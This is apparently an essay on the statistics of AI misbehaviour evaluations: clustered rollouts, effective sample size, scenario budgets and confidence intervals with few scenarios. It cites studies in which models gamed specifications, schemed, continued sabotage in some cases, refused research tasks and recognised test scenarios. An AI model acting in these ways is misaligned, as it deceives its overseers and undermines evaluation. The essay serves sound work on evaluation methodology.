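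The estimate of 0.70 for the invented data depends heavily on which five scenarios the evaluator happened to write. Leaving out scenario A lowers it to 0.47, and leaving out B raises it to 0.85. The textbook 95% interval runs from about 0.45 to 0.95, which corresponds to an effective size between 11 and 5. Even this interval assumes that the true rates follow a bell curve, and rates crowded near 0 and 1 do not. (The diabetes study used a different approximation for its intervals, which it describes as suited to large, normally distributed data. Five scenarios would satisfy neither condition.)

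More rollouts hardly help. Once m is large, the usual large-sample formula for the standard error of ρ̂ reduces to about

ρ(1 − ρ) × √(2 / (k − 1))

and the number of rollouts has dropped out. Mustahsan and colleagues advise evaluators to aim for a standard error of 0.03 or less, and found that their ICC estimates settled down after 8 to 16 trials per question on structured tasks and at least 32 on complex reasoning. Those numbers show how many trials it takes to pin down the ICC of the questions they had. They don't cover the uncertainty from having drawn those questions and not others. By the formula above, a standard error of 0.03 around an ICC of 0.65 would need about 116 questions, even with unlimited trials of each.

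So the evaluator with five scenarios shouldn't present 7.1 as a measured fact. The data support a weaker claim, that the effective sample size is probably around ten or fewer and far below 500.

### Unequal numbers of rollouts

Some scenarios end up with fewer rollouts than others, for example because runs crash or because an evaluator adds more runs where something interesting happened. If the evaluator then pools all rollouts into one percentage, scenarios with more rollouts get more weight. The design effect becomes

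1 + (Σmᵢ²/N − 1)ρ

where mᵢ is the number of rollouts of scenario i and N is the total. When the mᵢ are equal, this is the earlier formula. Suppose that the evaluator had run scenario A 300 times and the others 50 times each. Σmᵢ²/N is then 200, the design effect at ρ = 0.7 is about 140, and the effective size is 3.6. That is fewer than the number of scenarios, because the percentage now mostly reflects scenario A.

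Averaging the five scenarios' rates with equal weight avoids nearly all of this loss and brings the effective size back to 7.1. In the analysis-of-variance estimator, the exact replacement for m is (N − Σmᵢ²/N)/(k − 1), which is 75 here. The diabetes study used the average cluster size instead (100 here), which is close enough when sizes differ only moderately.

### Repeated runs in a study of 225 vignettes

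*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) provides an unusually complete set of figures for real models. The benchmark measures a model's cultural values by asking it to choose between two legitimate courses of action in a short story, or vignette. Of the 20 models tested, 17 responded to each of the 225 vignettes 30 times, giving 6,750 responses per model, and the other three responded to each vignette 50 times.

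The ICC ranged from 0.748 to 1.000 across the models, with a median of 0.985. Design effects ranged from 22.7 to 50.0, and effective sample sizes from 214 to 296, with a median of 227. Here the effective sample size is close to the number of vignettes. Didenko and colleagues calculate that treating the 6,750 runs as independent would make standard errors too small by a factor of about 5.5, roughly √30. They therefore analyse one proportion per vignette and report the repeated runs only as a measure of the model's consistency.

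These correlations are probably higher than a misbehaviour test would produce. The models ran at temperature zero, which removes most of the variation within a vignette, and several gave the same answer every time. The task was also a single choice between two options, whereas in a long sequence of actions an early difference can change the outcome. Both options were common choices overall, so the base rate allowed a high ICC.

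The same arithmetic applies to judge models. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate each item ten times. On one dataset, VerifyBench, the ICC lay between 0.50 and 0.93 among items with the same true answer, so ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Because the effective number can't exceed 1/ICC, with ICCs in this range a thousand ratings of one transcript by the same judge would be equivalent to at most two independent ratings.

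### Choosing which rollouts form a cluster

So far each scenario has been one cluster. Now suppose the evaluator writes 20 variants of each of the five stories, changing names, dates and a few sentences, and runs each variant five times, which still makes 500 rollouts. An analyst who treats the variants as separate scenarios would count 100 clusters of five rollouts. With ρ = 0.7 within each variant, the analyst would calculate a design effect of 1 + 4 × 0.7 = 3.8 and an effective sample size of 132.

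But if the small changes don't affect the model, all 20 variants of a story share one true rate. The 100 rollouts of a story are then as correlated as 100 rollouts of one scenario, and the effective size is 7.1, as before. The analyst's standard error is too small by a factor of more than four, because the formula treats rollouts of different variants as independent and so misses most of the correlation.

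Real variants will usually fall somewhere in between. Write ρᵥ for the correlation between two rollouts of the same variant and ρₛ for the correlation between rollouts of different variants of the same story. With v variants per story and m rollouts per variant, the design effect is

1 + (m − 1)ρᵥ + m(v − 1)ρₛ

In the example, with ρᵥ at 0.7, the effective sample size is 12 if ρₛ is 0.4 and 38 if ρₛ is 0.1. The correlation between variants, ρₛ, has such a large influence because, for each rollout, 95 other rollouts come from different variants of the same story and only four come from the same variant.

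Near-duplicates therefore belong to one family, and the family is the cluster. Evaluators can identify the clusters by asking what they would have to produce to extend the evaluation to new situations. If they would need a new story, the stories are the clusters, even if every variant has its own file and ID. This fits Abadie and colleagues' advice to cluster at the level at which the researcher sampled.

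Families can also form when a language model writes the scenarios. Didenko and colleagues' experts approved 91 vignettes from a first batch written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, and these served as seeds for the rest. Apart from one accidental duplicate, no two vignettes shared more than half their wording by the researchers' overlap measure. Literal copies are therefore unlikely, but two vignettes can still present the same dilemma in different words. Any resemblance between a seed and the vignettes generated from it would reduce the effective size below 227.

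Clustering can change the verdict on a clean result as well. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates that, for a harm that occurs in 1% of trials, 299 prompts without a harmful response keep the risk of a false certification below 5%. AdvBench, a set of 520 attack prompts, is large enough, provided that the trials are approximately independent. If the prompts came in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1, their effective number would be 274. (This is a rough guide only, since the chance of seeing no harm at all depends on more than the variance.)

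A single evaluation can mix very different kinds of cluster. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) used eight settings to test how often models such as o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 score well by doing something their users didn't intend. In the sales setting, the model can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale, and every result comes from one prompt run 100 times. Two coding settings draw on 80 different programming problems, each with one test that expects a wrong answer. All the frontier models gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the settings.

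That study's error bars are Wilson intervals, which treat every run as an independent trial. Such an interval is appropriate for a model's average over the eight settings if the claim is only about those eight. If the claim is about specification gaming in general, each setting is a cluster (even the 80 coding problems count as one, because they all offer the same kind of opportunity), and the average carries no more information than 8/ρ independent observations, or about 27 if ρ is 0.3.

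### Inferring clusters from the text of the prompts

When a benchmark has hundreds of prompts and no record of how they were produced, nobody may know which ones are related. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, presented at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) propose a way to infer the clusters. They start from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They first checked whether prompts in popular benchmarks cluster, using a statistic that is near 0.5 for randomly scattered points and near 1 for tight clusters. Every benchmark or category they examined scored above 0.6, and history questions in MMLU, a large test of knowledge, scored 0.896.

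Their model treats the number of clusters as unknown. For each candidate number, an algorithm groups the prompts whose embeddings are most alike, and the model assumes that all prompts in a group have the same success rate. It gives more weight to candidate numbers whose groupings explain the observed outcomes well. The overall score is the unweighted average of the clusters' success rates, so forty near-copies of one attack count as one attack.

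They tested the method on four sets of attack prompts and two small language models, with 25 runs of each combination. It reduced average prediction error by 4% to 73% compared with simpler methods. They estimate that current practice overstates the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

The correction can change which model looks more vulnerable, depending on how the prompts are clustered. On attacks involving terminal control codes, the ordinary success rates were 31% against the model Mamba and 21% against Pythia. Clustering by embeddings changed them to 26% and 24%. Grouping the prompts by hand instead gave 20% and 23%, which made Pythia look slightly more vulnerable.

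For Mamba, the ordinary interval ran from 22% to 40%, and the clustered one only from 24% to 28%. The clustered interval is narrower, despite the smaller number of independent samples, because the clustered analysis estimates the average over the clusters in the benchmark, and 25 runs of several prompts are enough to estimate each cluster's rate fairly precisely. The interval therefore supports a claim about that fixed set of clusters.

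Embeddings also seem less suited to agent scenarios than to short attack prompts. Two versions of a long scenario that differ only in one sentence threatening the model with replacement may have almost identical embeddings but produce very different behaviour. A story about a hospital and a story about a bank may exploit the same weakness even though their embeddings differ. An evaluator who wrote the scenarios usually knows more about how they are related than embeddings can show, but embeddings are a useful check on a large inherited set.

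### Small correlations between school subjects

In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) found much lower ICCs on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. He compared each neighbouring pair among the ten best models on a public leaderboard. With subjects as clusters, the median ICC for the nine comparisons was 0.0010, about a thousandth of the median in the vignette study.

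The two numbers measure different things. For each question, Kotawala subtracts one model's score from the other's, and his ICC measures how similar these paired differences are within a subject. If physics is hard for both models, the subtraction cancels that out and leaves only an advantage that one model has specifically in physics. His clusters also contain hundreds of different questions, whereas those in the vignette study contain repeated answers to one question. A correlation of 0.001 therefore gives no reason to think that repeated rollouts of a blackmail scenario are nearly independent.

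*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) also defines its ICC on paired differences, but its clusters are tasks and their members are repeated runs. The same formula for the effective size applies in each case, but it uses the correlation of a different quantity. An evaluator who borrows a published ICC therefore has to check what the clusters were and whether the outcome was a rate or a difference.

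Even the tiny correlations in MMLU-Pro matter, because a subject has about 859 questions on average. The median design effect was 1.88. In the comparison between the fourth and fifth models, the ICC was 0.036 and the design effect was 31.5, because the gap between them came mostly from particular subjects. Kotawala calculated how many questions it would take to detect each gap with 80% probability. Accounting for clustering raised that number from 432 to 13,621 for this pair, which is more than the benchmark contains. It also raised the number of comparisons for which the benchmark was too small from four of nine to six.

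With only 14 subjects, each ICC is uncertain, so Kotawala repeatedly resampled the subjects and recomputed the results. In 99.9% of the resamples, at least five of the nine comparisons remained out of reach. The number out of reach depended more on how clusters were defined. As expected, randomly formed clusters gave correlations near zero and brought the count back to four. Splitting each subject in half gave five, and grouping the questions into four levels of difficulty gave all nine.

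That last grouping is the least convincing. Kotawala sorted the questions by how often the ten models had answered them correctly, so the clusters come from the outcomes rather than from how the benchmark was assembled. An evaluator who sorted scenarios into "tempting" and "harmless" ones after seeing the misbehaviour results would likewise find a high correlation inside each group, whatever the scenarios had in common. The evaluator should define clusters by how the scenarios were written, before looking at the misbehaviour rates.

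## Dividing a budget between scenarios and rollouts

An evaluator who wants to make a claim about scenarios in general has to decide how many to write and how often to run each one. Multiplying out the design effect gives the variance of the average for k scenarios with m rollouts each. If σ² is the variance of a single outcome, μ(1 − μ), then

Var = (σ²/k) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

More scenarios shrink the whole expression, while more rollouts shrink only the second term in the bracket.

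With 500 rollouts and ρ = 0.7, five scenarios of 100 rollouts give a variance of 0.703/5, or 0.141, times σ². Fifty scenarios of ten rollouts give 0.73/50, or 0.0146, times σ², which is almost ten times smaller. For the invented dataset, where σ² is about 0.223, the standard error would fall from 17.7 to 5.7 percentage points. This comparison leaves out the work of writing 45 more scenarios.

### The best number of rollouts per scenario

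Suppose that one scenario costs as much as c rollouts. If building and debugging it takes $1,000 of someone's time and a rollout costs $5, then c is 200. The whole evaluation costs k(c + m), measured in rollouts, so a budget of B buys B/(c + m) scenarios. Putting this in place of k gives

Var = (σ²/B) × (c + m) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

Multiplying out the two brackets produces four terms, and only two of them contain m: mρ, which grows with m, and c(1 − ρ)/m, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of rollouts per scenario is

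m* = √[ c × (1 − ρ)/ρ ]

The best number of rollouts per scenario doesn't depend on the budget, so an evaluator with more money should write more scenarios and keep running each one the same number of times. With c = 200, the formula gives about 9 rollouts per scenario if ρ is 0.7 and about 42 if ρ is 0.1.

Choosing an m slightly above or below the best value adds little variance. The table shows how much variance different choices of m add for the same total budget when c is 200.

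| Rollouts per scenario | Extra variance if ρ = 0.7 | Extra variance if ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 584% |
| 5 | 2% | 95% |
| 9 | 0% | 42% |
| 20 | 3% | 9% |
| 42 | 12% | 0% |
| 100 | 38% | 11% |

An evaluator with no idea of ρ could reasonably choose 20.

When scenarios are this expensive, rearranging a fixed budget helps less than you might expect from the tenfold figure. The original five scenarios with 100 rollouts each cost 1,500 units. The same budget covers seven scenarios with nine rollouts each, which lowers the standard error only from 17.7 to 15.3 points. Fifty scenarios with ten rollouts each would cost 10,500 units. The additional 9,000 units should still go to new scenarios, because spending them on more rollouts of the original five would leave the standard error at 17.7 points.

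The best number of rollouts per scenario, m, falls when scenarios cost less to write. If a language model writes each scenario for the cost of two rollouts, the best m is about 1 when ρ is 0.7 and about 4 when ρ is 0.1. Even when the best m is 1, it's worth running at least some scenarios twice, because single runs can't separate differences between scenarios from chance.

### Getting ρ from a pilot, and how wrong it can be

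The formula needs a value of ρ before the main evaluation has run. Evaluators can estimate ρ by running a few scenarios several times each and applying the analysis-of-variance estimator. Used as a pilot, the five invented scenarios give an estimate of 0.70, with an interval from about 0.45 to 0.95. As ρ rises across that interval, the best m falls from 16 to 3.

This uncertainty matters little for the number of rollouts, since choosing nine adds only about 2% to the variance at either end of the range. It matters much more for the number of scenarios. To reach a standard error of 5 points with nine rollouts each, the evaluator would need 46 scenarios if ρ is 0.45 and 86 if it is 0.95. (Both numbers also rely on the pilot's estimate of σ².)

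A pilot should also have many scenarios and few rollouts of each. By the usual large-sample formula, which assumes bell-shaped variation, 20 scenarios with five rollouts each would estimate a ρ of 0.7 with a standard error of about 0.08. Five scenarios with 100 rollouts each would use five times as many rollouts in total, but the standard error would be larger, at about 0.15.

A pilot can give a misleading estimate of ρ for reasons that a larger sample wouldn't fix. Scenarios that someone has revised until the model misbehaved may have a different ρ from fresh drafts. An estimate from another model may not apply, because ρ changes with the base rate. If no rollout in the pilot shows the behaviour, both mean squares are zero, so the estimate is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The evaluator can then only plan for a range of assumed values of ρ.

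### When many rollouts per scenario are worth it

A behaviour that is rare within every scenario needs many rollouts per scenario. If a model misbehaves in 1% of rollouts, ten rollouts of a scenario will include no misbehaviour about 90% of the time, and it takes about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The allocation formula also gives a large m when scenario rates are spread evenly between 0 and 2%, because ρ is then about 0.003. With c = 200, the best m is about 240.

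A low overall rate can also come from misbehaviour concentrated in a few scenarios. Suppose one scenario in 50 makes the model misbehave every time and the other 49 never do. The average rate is 2%, but ρ is 1, so repeating a scenario adds no information. Five randomly drawn scenarios would miss the problem 90% of the time, however often the evaluator ran them.

Many rollouts also make sense when the evaluation is about one particular scenario. For example, a developer might reconstruct a real incident to test whether a fix has worked. If the model misbehaves in 60% of runs, 100 rollouts give a standard error of 4.9 percentage points, and 1,000 give 1.5. The developer isn't generalising to other scenarios, so the between-scenario term doesn't apply.

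The remaining case is measuring a small difference between two conditions, because each scenario's general tendency cancels out when both conditions use the same scenarios. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after further training on 104 booking tasks. The two success rates, 53.4% and 62.7%, had standard errors of 3.3 and 3.5 points, but the 9.3-point difference had a standard error of only 1.1 points.

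For a comparison, (1 − ρ)/ρ in the formula becomes the run-to-run variance of the difference divided by the variance of the condition's true effect between scenarios. In the invented data, the average run-to-run variance is 0.0776 per condition, or 0.155 for a difference. If the effect varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best number is about 79 rollouts per condition in each scenario. If it varies by 20 points, the number drops to about 20. (This assumes that adding the second condition costs nothing beyond its rollouts.)

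### Writing scenarios by hand or by crossing factors

Usually, though, the evaluator needs more scenarios. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier tests of scheming had a few dozen scenarios at most. Building scenarios by hand is slow, but an author can start from real files and working practices and choose a new story each time. Scenarios written by several people from different fields are probably more independent than the same number written by one person, who tends to reuse the same temptations.

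Factorial variation is cheaper. The author lists a few features, writes several options for each, and combines them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a test of research sabotage this way, which Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, describe. In every scenario, the model under test is a research assistant inside an AI company and has to change, improve or monitor some AI model. Four factors vary:

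- the motivation of the research, such as reducing a model's self-preservation or improving its mathematics
- the research activity, such as generating training data or choosing a monitor
- whether the model being changed is the model under test itself, which the researchers call a replacement threat
- whether the model works alone or with a user

How much independent information the combinations add depends on which factors affect the behaviour. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 or a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, but Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview often refused to help. These refusals depended mostly on the motivation of the research, and removing the replacement threat did not change the overall refusal rate. For estimating refusals, a scenario with the threat and the same scenario without it are therefore nearly duplicates. Running both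 versions was still useful because it showed that the threat had little effect.

A thousand variants of one story may add little for the same reason. If the results from any two variants have a correlation of 0.4, the average over all the variants can't be more precise than an average of 1/0.4, or 2.5, independent observations. The evaluator has to write another story to raise that limit.

Crossing can also make scenarios somewhat less realistic, since nobody designs each combination as a believable whole. Souly and colleagues had a related problem with their ordinary research tasks. They had told the language model running the scenarios to look for misalignment, and it sometimes rewrote harmless tasks to make them troubling. For example, a task about improving a model's mathematics became one about teaching models to solve homework problems instead of giving pedagogical advice, and models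 sometimes refused to do it. The team removed the instruction for some of the tests.

### Scenarios generated by language models

Petri, the open-source tool that AISI built on, needs only a written description of a scenario. A language model called the evaluator makes up the users and the tool output during each run, but every run of one description still follows the same story.

The improvised surroundings can look fake. Souly and colleagues found that the evaluator sometimes invented suspiciously convenient tools, gave obviously false tool outputs or played an unconvincing user. They wrote a fixed set of tools and instructions imitating Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Sonnet 4.5 judged the new transcripts less test-like than the originals in 74% of comparisons. On everyday tasks, the best model distinguished the new transcripts from real use with only 62% accuracy, compared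 with 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios remained easy to recognise because their subject matter was so unusual.

Rollouts are also harder to count in Petri, because the evaluator can rewind a conversation and try a different approach, often after the model has refused or said that it may be in a test. Souly and colleagues therefore report the outcome on the last branch, the outcome on any branch, and the average over branches. Branches are not independent rollouts, because they share an opening and the evaluator creates them in response to what happened earlier. The "any branch" rate also rises with the number of branches. If each branch had an independent 5% chance of misbehaviour, the chance of seeing it in at least one of five branches would be 23%.

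Bloom, whose developers ran 50 scenarios five times each, also uses language models to write the scenarios. At ρ = 0.7, those 250 rollouts would have an effective sample size of about 66, compared with about 7 for five scenarios run 50 times each. The figure of 66 assumes that the 50 scenarios are independent, which is less certain when one model has written them all from one brief.

SchemeArena goes further, with 400 generated scenarios. Ruan and colleagues had three models write them and varied them across 935 combinations of tool categories, ten kinds of long-term goal, and four kinds of harm, such as inserting a security flaw. This variety should make the scenarios less alike than rewordings of one prompt, but they still share a generation prompt and a focus on coding and file systems. If scenarios by the same generator had a correlation of only 0.02, the 400 would provide about as much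 evidence as 110 independent ones about scenarios that other generators might write. That correlation wouldn't matter for a claim limited to these three generators.

Human raters scored the realism of 40 scenarios from 1 to 4. They gave high marks to the plausibility of the setting (3.83) and the agent's role (3.88), and lower marks to whether the task could be solved (2.70) and whether the tools suited it (2.93). The low mark for solvability is a weakness because Ruan and colleagues wanted every task to be achievable without scheming.

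Their selection of scenarios also limits how far the results generalize. They first ran each draft scenario with a long-term goal and a light hint to pursue it, and kept the draft only if at least one of four models schemed. With the goal and hint removed, the models they then tested still schemed in 22% to 32% of runs. The rates would probably be lower if the drafts that failed the filter were included.

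The filter's reliability depended on the judge model. When Ruan and colleagues compared the judge with human labels, it flagged every scheming run, and its overall accuracy and the share of its flags that were correct were both 83.03%. This combination is possible only if the judge flagged every run in the sample, so the comparison provides no evidence that it can recognise a run without scheming.

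### How many situations are in AISI's 297 scenarios?

UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes a larger version of the institute's sabotage test, with 297 "distinct scenarios". AISI used it in 2026 on pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, and on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Each model had to complete whole research tasks on its own. A judge model flagged some transcripts, but human reviewers attributed the flags to errors by the judge and found no spontaneous sabotage. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused.

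Each of the 297 scenarios is a different combination of a motivation, a research method, and the presence or absence of a threat to the model. The model is always a research agent inside an AI company, so these are not 297 separate stories. AISI's post doesn't give the number of motivations or methods. Because 297 is odd, the suite can't include every pair of motivation and method both with and without the threat.

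If the 297 scenarios came from 20 motivations, and scenarios with the same motivation had a correlation of 0.3, one run of each would be worth about 58 independent observations. (The 20 and the 0.3 are invented.) The real correlation for sabotage can't be estimated from the results, because no sabotage occurred. The suite covers the company research setting far better than five scenarios could, but it provides little evidence about sabotage in a hospital or a bank.

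A single cause could also affect every scenario. When asked, all the models reliably distinguished the test scenarios from real use. If a model behaves well because it recognises the test, another 297 scenarios of the same kind would show the same good behaviour, and the variance formula would wrongly count them as independent evidence.

AISI also tested whether models would continue sabotage already under way. A separate model wrote transcripts in which an agent begins to sabotage its task, and the researchers cut them at various points and let the tested model continue. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. Cuts of the same transcript share a beginning, so uncertainty estimates for these rates should treat each original transcript as a cluster.

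### Stopping early with optstop

Evaluators can also free up money by ending runs that no longer add much information. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, AISI's open-source software for doing this. While an evaluation runs, the software repeatedly calculates a 97% credible interval for each item (a question or scenario) and for the average of each group of items. Such an interval contains the true value with 97% probability if the statistical model is right. The software stops running an item or group when its interval is narrow enough. In the main tests, the limit was a width of 5 points.

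The software can also stop when the interval has almost stopped shrinking, even if it is still wide. If the estimated rate is below 1%, the software multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the limit, so that it doesn't stop before a rare event has had a chance to appear. Pilditch had rare successes in mind, but the rule would work equally well for rare misbehaviour if evaluators score misbehaviour as 1.

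Pilditch tested the method in nine settings, each with about 200 items and ten runs per item. He completed every run and then checked where the software would have stopped. It would have skipped 57% to 97% of the planned runs and changed the average score by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. For yes/no scores, the type most misbehaviour tests use, it would have skipped 59% to 84%. The tests used mathematics, science, general knowledge and writing benchmarks, so the savings on agent scenarios could be quite different.

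A stopping rule can't make up for too few scenarios, because optstop estimates the average over only the tested scenarios. Even with five scenarios, more rollouts can make the interval around that average as narrow as desired. In the invented dataset, about 117 rollouts per scenario would narrow the interval to a width of 5 points. The software would then stop, but the standard error for the wider population of scenarios would still be 17.7 points.

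Pilditch's own simulation seems to show this gap. He drew items from a population, simulated ten runs of each, and found that 94% intervals contained the population mean only about 80% of the time. He attributes this mainly to the limited sample size, but the variance formula suggests a more specific cause. In his set-up ρ is 1/11, so ρ equals (1 − ρ)/10 and half of the variance comes from which items were drawn. An interval that leaves out this half should contain the population mean about 82% of the time, close to what he found. With five scenarios of 100 rollouts each and ρ = 0.7, the same kind of interval would contain it only about 10% of the time.

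The software can also save rollouts by skipping scenarios. In four of the nine settings, it would have stopped before running every item once, and in one of those it would have stopped after 54 of the 200 items. For a population claim, an evaluator who has already paid for the scenarios should run each at least once before stopping early under any rule. Early stopping is more useful for cutting repeated runs. If it saves 1,400 of 2,000 planned rollouts and a new scenario costs as much as 200 rollouts, the savings pay for six more scenarios with nine rollouts each.

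## Computing an interval from a handful of scenarios

An evaluator who makes a population claim has to turn five scenario rates into an interval. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, which adds a term to the ordinary one for every pair of outcomes from the same cluster:

SE_clustered = √[ SE² + (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Σ_{l≠j} (yᵢⱼ − ȳ)(yᵢₗ − ȳ) ]

Here n is the total number of rollouts and ȳ is the overall average. For two rollouts of the same scenario, the product of their deviations from ȳ is positive and raises the variance if their outcomes match, and is negative and lowers it if they differ. In the invented dataset, these pairs account for 98% of the variance.

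With equal numbers of rollouts, the formula becomes much simpler. Inside one scenario, the sum of all the products, including each deviation multiplied by itself, is the square of the scenario's total deviation, m(p̂ᵢ − ȳ). Since n = km, the m cancels:

SE_clustered = (1/k) × √Σ(p̂ᵢ − ȳ)²

So the formula uses only the five scenario rates. For the invented data it gives (1/5) × √0.7275, or 17.1 percentage points, against 2.1 for the naive formula. The textbook standard error for the mean of five numbers divides by k(k − 1) instead of k², which raises the variance by a factor of k/(k − 1) and gives the 19.1 points used earlier. Miller's formula leaves this factor out. (For a claim about only these five scenarios, the standard error is still 1.2 points.)

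Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic models on three public benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM has each mathematics question in several languages.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered SE | Naive SE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 1.34 | 0.44 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.62 | 0.86 | 1.88 |
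| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 1.10 |

The ratios imply within-cluster correlations of roughly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Miller concludes that the intervals in the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models are probably too narrow for reading comprehension. In the invented dataset the ratio is about 8, because each cluster has 100 members and a correlation of 0.7. The number of clusters differs even more. Miller multiplies the clustered standard error by 1.96 to get a 95% interval, which is reasonable with 250 clusters but not with five.

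### Why the formula fails with few clusters

The clustered formula makes two errors when the number of scenarios, k, is small. One is that it underestimates the variance. The population mean is unknown, so the formula measures each scenario's distance from the average of the observed rates. That average is closer to the observed rates, in total squared distance, than the population mean is. The estimated variance is therefore (k − 1)/k of the true value on average, which is 20% too small with five scenarios. Multiplying by k/(k − 1) removes this bias.

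The other error is the multiplier. The value 1.96 comes from the normal distribution and would be right if the evaluator knew the standard error exactly. Five scenarios give only a rough estimate of it. Sometimes the five rates happen to lie close together, and the interval is then far too short. Student's t distribution allows for this with a larger multiplier, which depends on the degrees of freedom, here k − 1. If the scenario rates follow a bell curve, we can calculate how often Miller's interval would contain the population mean:

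| Scenarios | Correct multiplier (t) | Actual coverage of the "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 60% |
| 5 | 2.78 | 85% |
| 10 | 2.26 | 90% |
| 20 | 2.09 | 93% |
| 60 | 2.00 | 94% |

Economists found the same problem in regressions. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2007), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, warn that standard tests can reject true hypotheses too often when there are 5 to 30 clusters. In their simulations, tests meant to reject a true hypothesis 5% of the time did so about 10% of the time. (This is Douglas Miller, not the Evan Miller who wrote about language models.)

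### The t interval

The simplest remedy is to correct the standard error and use the t multiplier. *Unbiased estimation of the OLS covariance matrix when the errors are clustered* (2022) recommends a t distribution when there are few clusters, and notes that the statistics package Stata uses one with k − 1 degrees of freedom for clustered regressions. For the invented data, the half-width is 2.776 × 19.1, or 53 points, so the interval runs from −19% to 87%.

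A rate can't be negative, so the evaluator can report 0% to 87%. Cutting off the negative values doesn't change how often such intervals contain the true mean. However, a lower end this far below zero suggests that the bell-curve assumption is poor. Scenario rates lie between 0% and 100%, and three in this dataset are at or below 10%.

The shape of the population can affect coverage more than the choice of multiplier. In Milletarì and Kundu's small population, three quarters of scenarios have a rate of 0.2, one quarter have a rate of 0.8, and the mean is 35%. Suppose an evaluator draws five scenarios and runs each often enough to measure its rate precisely. In 24% of such draws, all five scenarios have the low rate. Their estimated rates then hardly differ, so the interval is narrow, lies around 20%, and misses the true mean. Because of these draws, the t interval contains the mean only about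 76% of the time. Miller's interval contains it about 75% of the time, so correcting the formula barely improves coverage here. With ten scenarios, the t interval's coverage rises to about 94%, mainly because the evaluator is much less likely to miss all the high-rate scenarios.

An evaluator can compute an interval without assuming anything about the shape of the population. The evaluator decides in advance to count the scenarios in which the model misbehaves more than half the time, which is two out of five in the invented data. The Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact but usually conservative interval for a proportion, then puts the share of such scenarios in the population between 5% and 85%. These scenarios have rates between 50% and 100%, and all others have rates between 0% and 50%. The population mean must therefore be between 0.5 × 5%, or about 3%, and 50% + 0.5 × 85%, or about 93%.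 (This ignores the small chance that scenario B's true rate is below one half.) If all five scenarios had low rates, the same method would give 0% to 76%, which includes the 35% that the t interval missed.

This calculation needs only independent draws of scenarios. It also shows how little five draws can establish without further assumptions.

### When scenarios have different numbers of rollouts

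Bell and McCaffrey proposed a more general correction in 2002. It enlarges each cluster's contribution to the variance according to how strongly that cluster pulls the estimate towards its own data, and it calculates the degrees of freedom from the design instead of using k − 1. When every scenario has the same number of rollouts, the correction for an average is exactly k/(k − 1) and the degrees of freedom are k − 1, so the result is the t interval again.

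The answer changes when scenarios have unequal numbers of rollouts. Suppose, as before, that the evaluator ran scenario A 300 times and the others 50 times each, and pooled all the rollouts. With the same scenario rates, the pooled percentage is 65%, mostly because of A. The uncorrected clustered standard error is 21 percentage points, and the Bell-McCaffrey correction raises it to 32. The degrees of freedom drop from 4 to about 2.1, which raises the multiplier to about 4.2. The resulting interval covers the whole range from 0% to 100%.

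Even this may be too optimistic. Bell and McCaffrey derived the adjustment for independent errors with equal variance, but rollouts of one scenario are strongly correlated. At ρ = 0.7, the corrected variance in this example would average about 58% of the true variance. *Unbiased estimation of the OLS covariance matrix when the errors are clustered* describes a variant by Imbens and Kolesár that allows for a common correlation within clusters when calculating the degrees of freedom, which would be about 1.35 here. Weighting the five scenario rates equally brings back the estimate of 33.6% and the ordinary t interval.

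A related method, the jackknife, leaves out one cluster at a time and records how far the estimate moves. *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* (2026) describes a recent version by Hansen. For an average of equally weighted scenarios, its standard error is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In the invented data, leaving out A lowers the average from 33.6% to 18%, and leaving out E raises it to 42%. The five changes give a standard error of 21.3 points, slightly more than 19.1. The individual changes are worth reporting too, because they show that nearly half of the headline figure depends on scenario A.

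### The wild cluster bootstrap and its 32 patterns

A bootstrap uses the observed data to simulate how an estimate would vary in repeated studies. Cameron and colleagues proposed the wild cluster bootstrap for data with few clusters. To test whether the population mean could be some value μ₀, it goes through these steps:

1. Subtract μ₀ from every outcome.
2. For each scenario, toss a fair coin. On heads, leave all its deviations alone, and on tails, reverse the sign of all of them.
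3. Calculate the t statistic for the altered data.
4. Repeat with new coin tosses and find how often the statistic is at least as far from zero as the one from the real data. This share is the p-value.

All rollouts of one scenario flip together, so the altered data keep the correlation within scenarios. In simulations by Cameron and colleagues, bootstrap methods of this general type could reduce error rates of 10% to the intended 5%.

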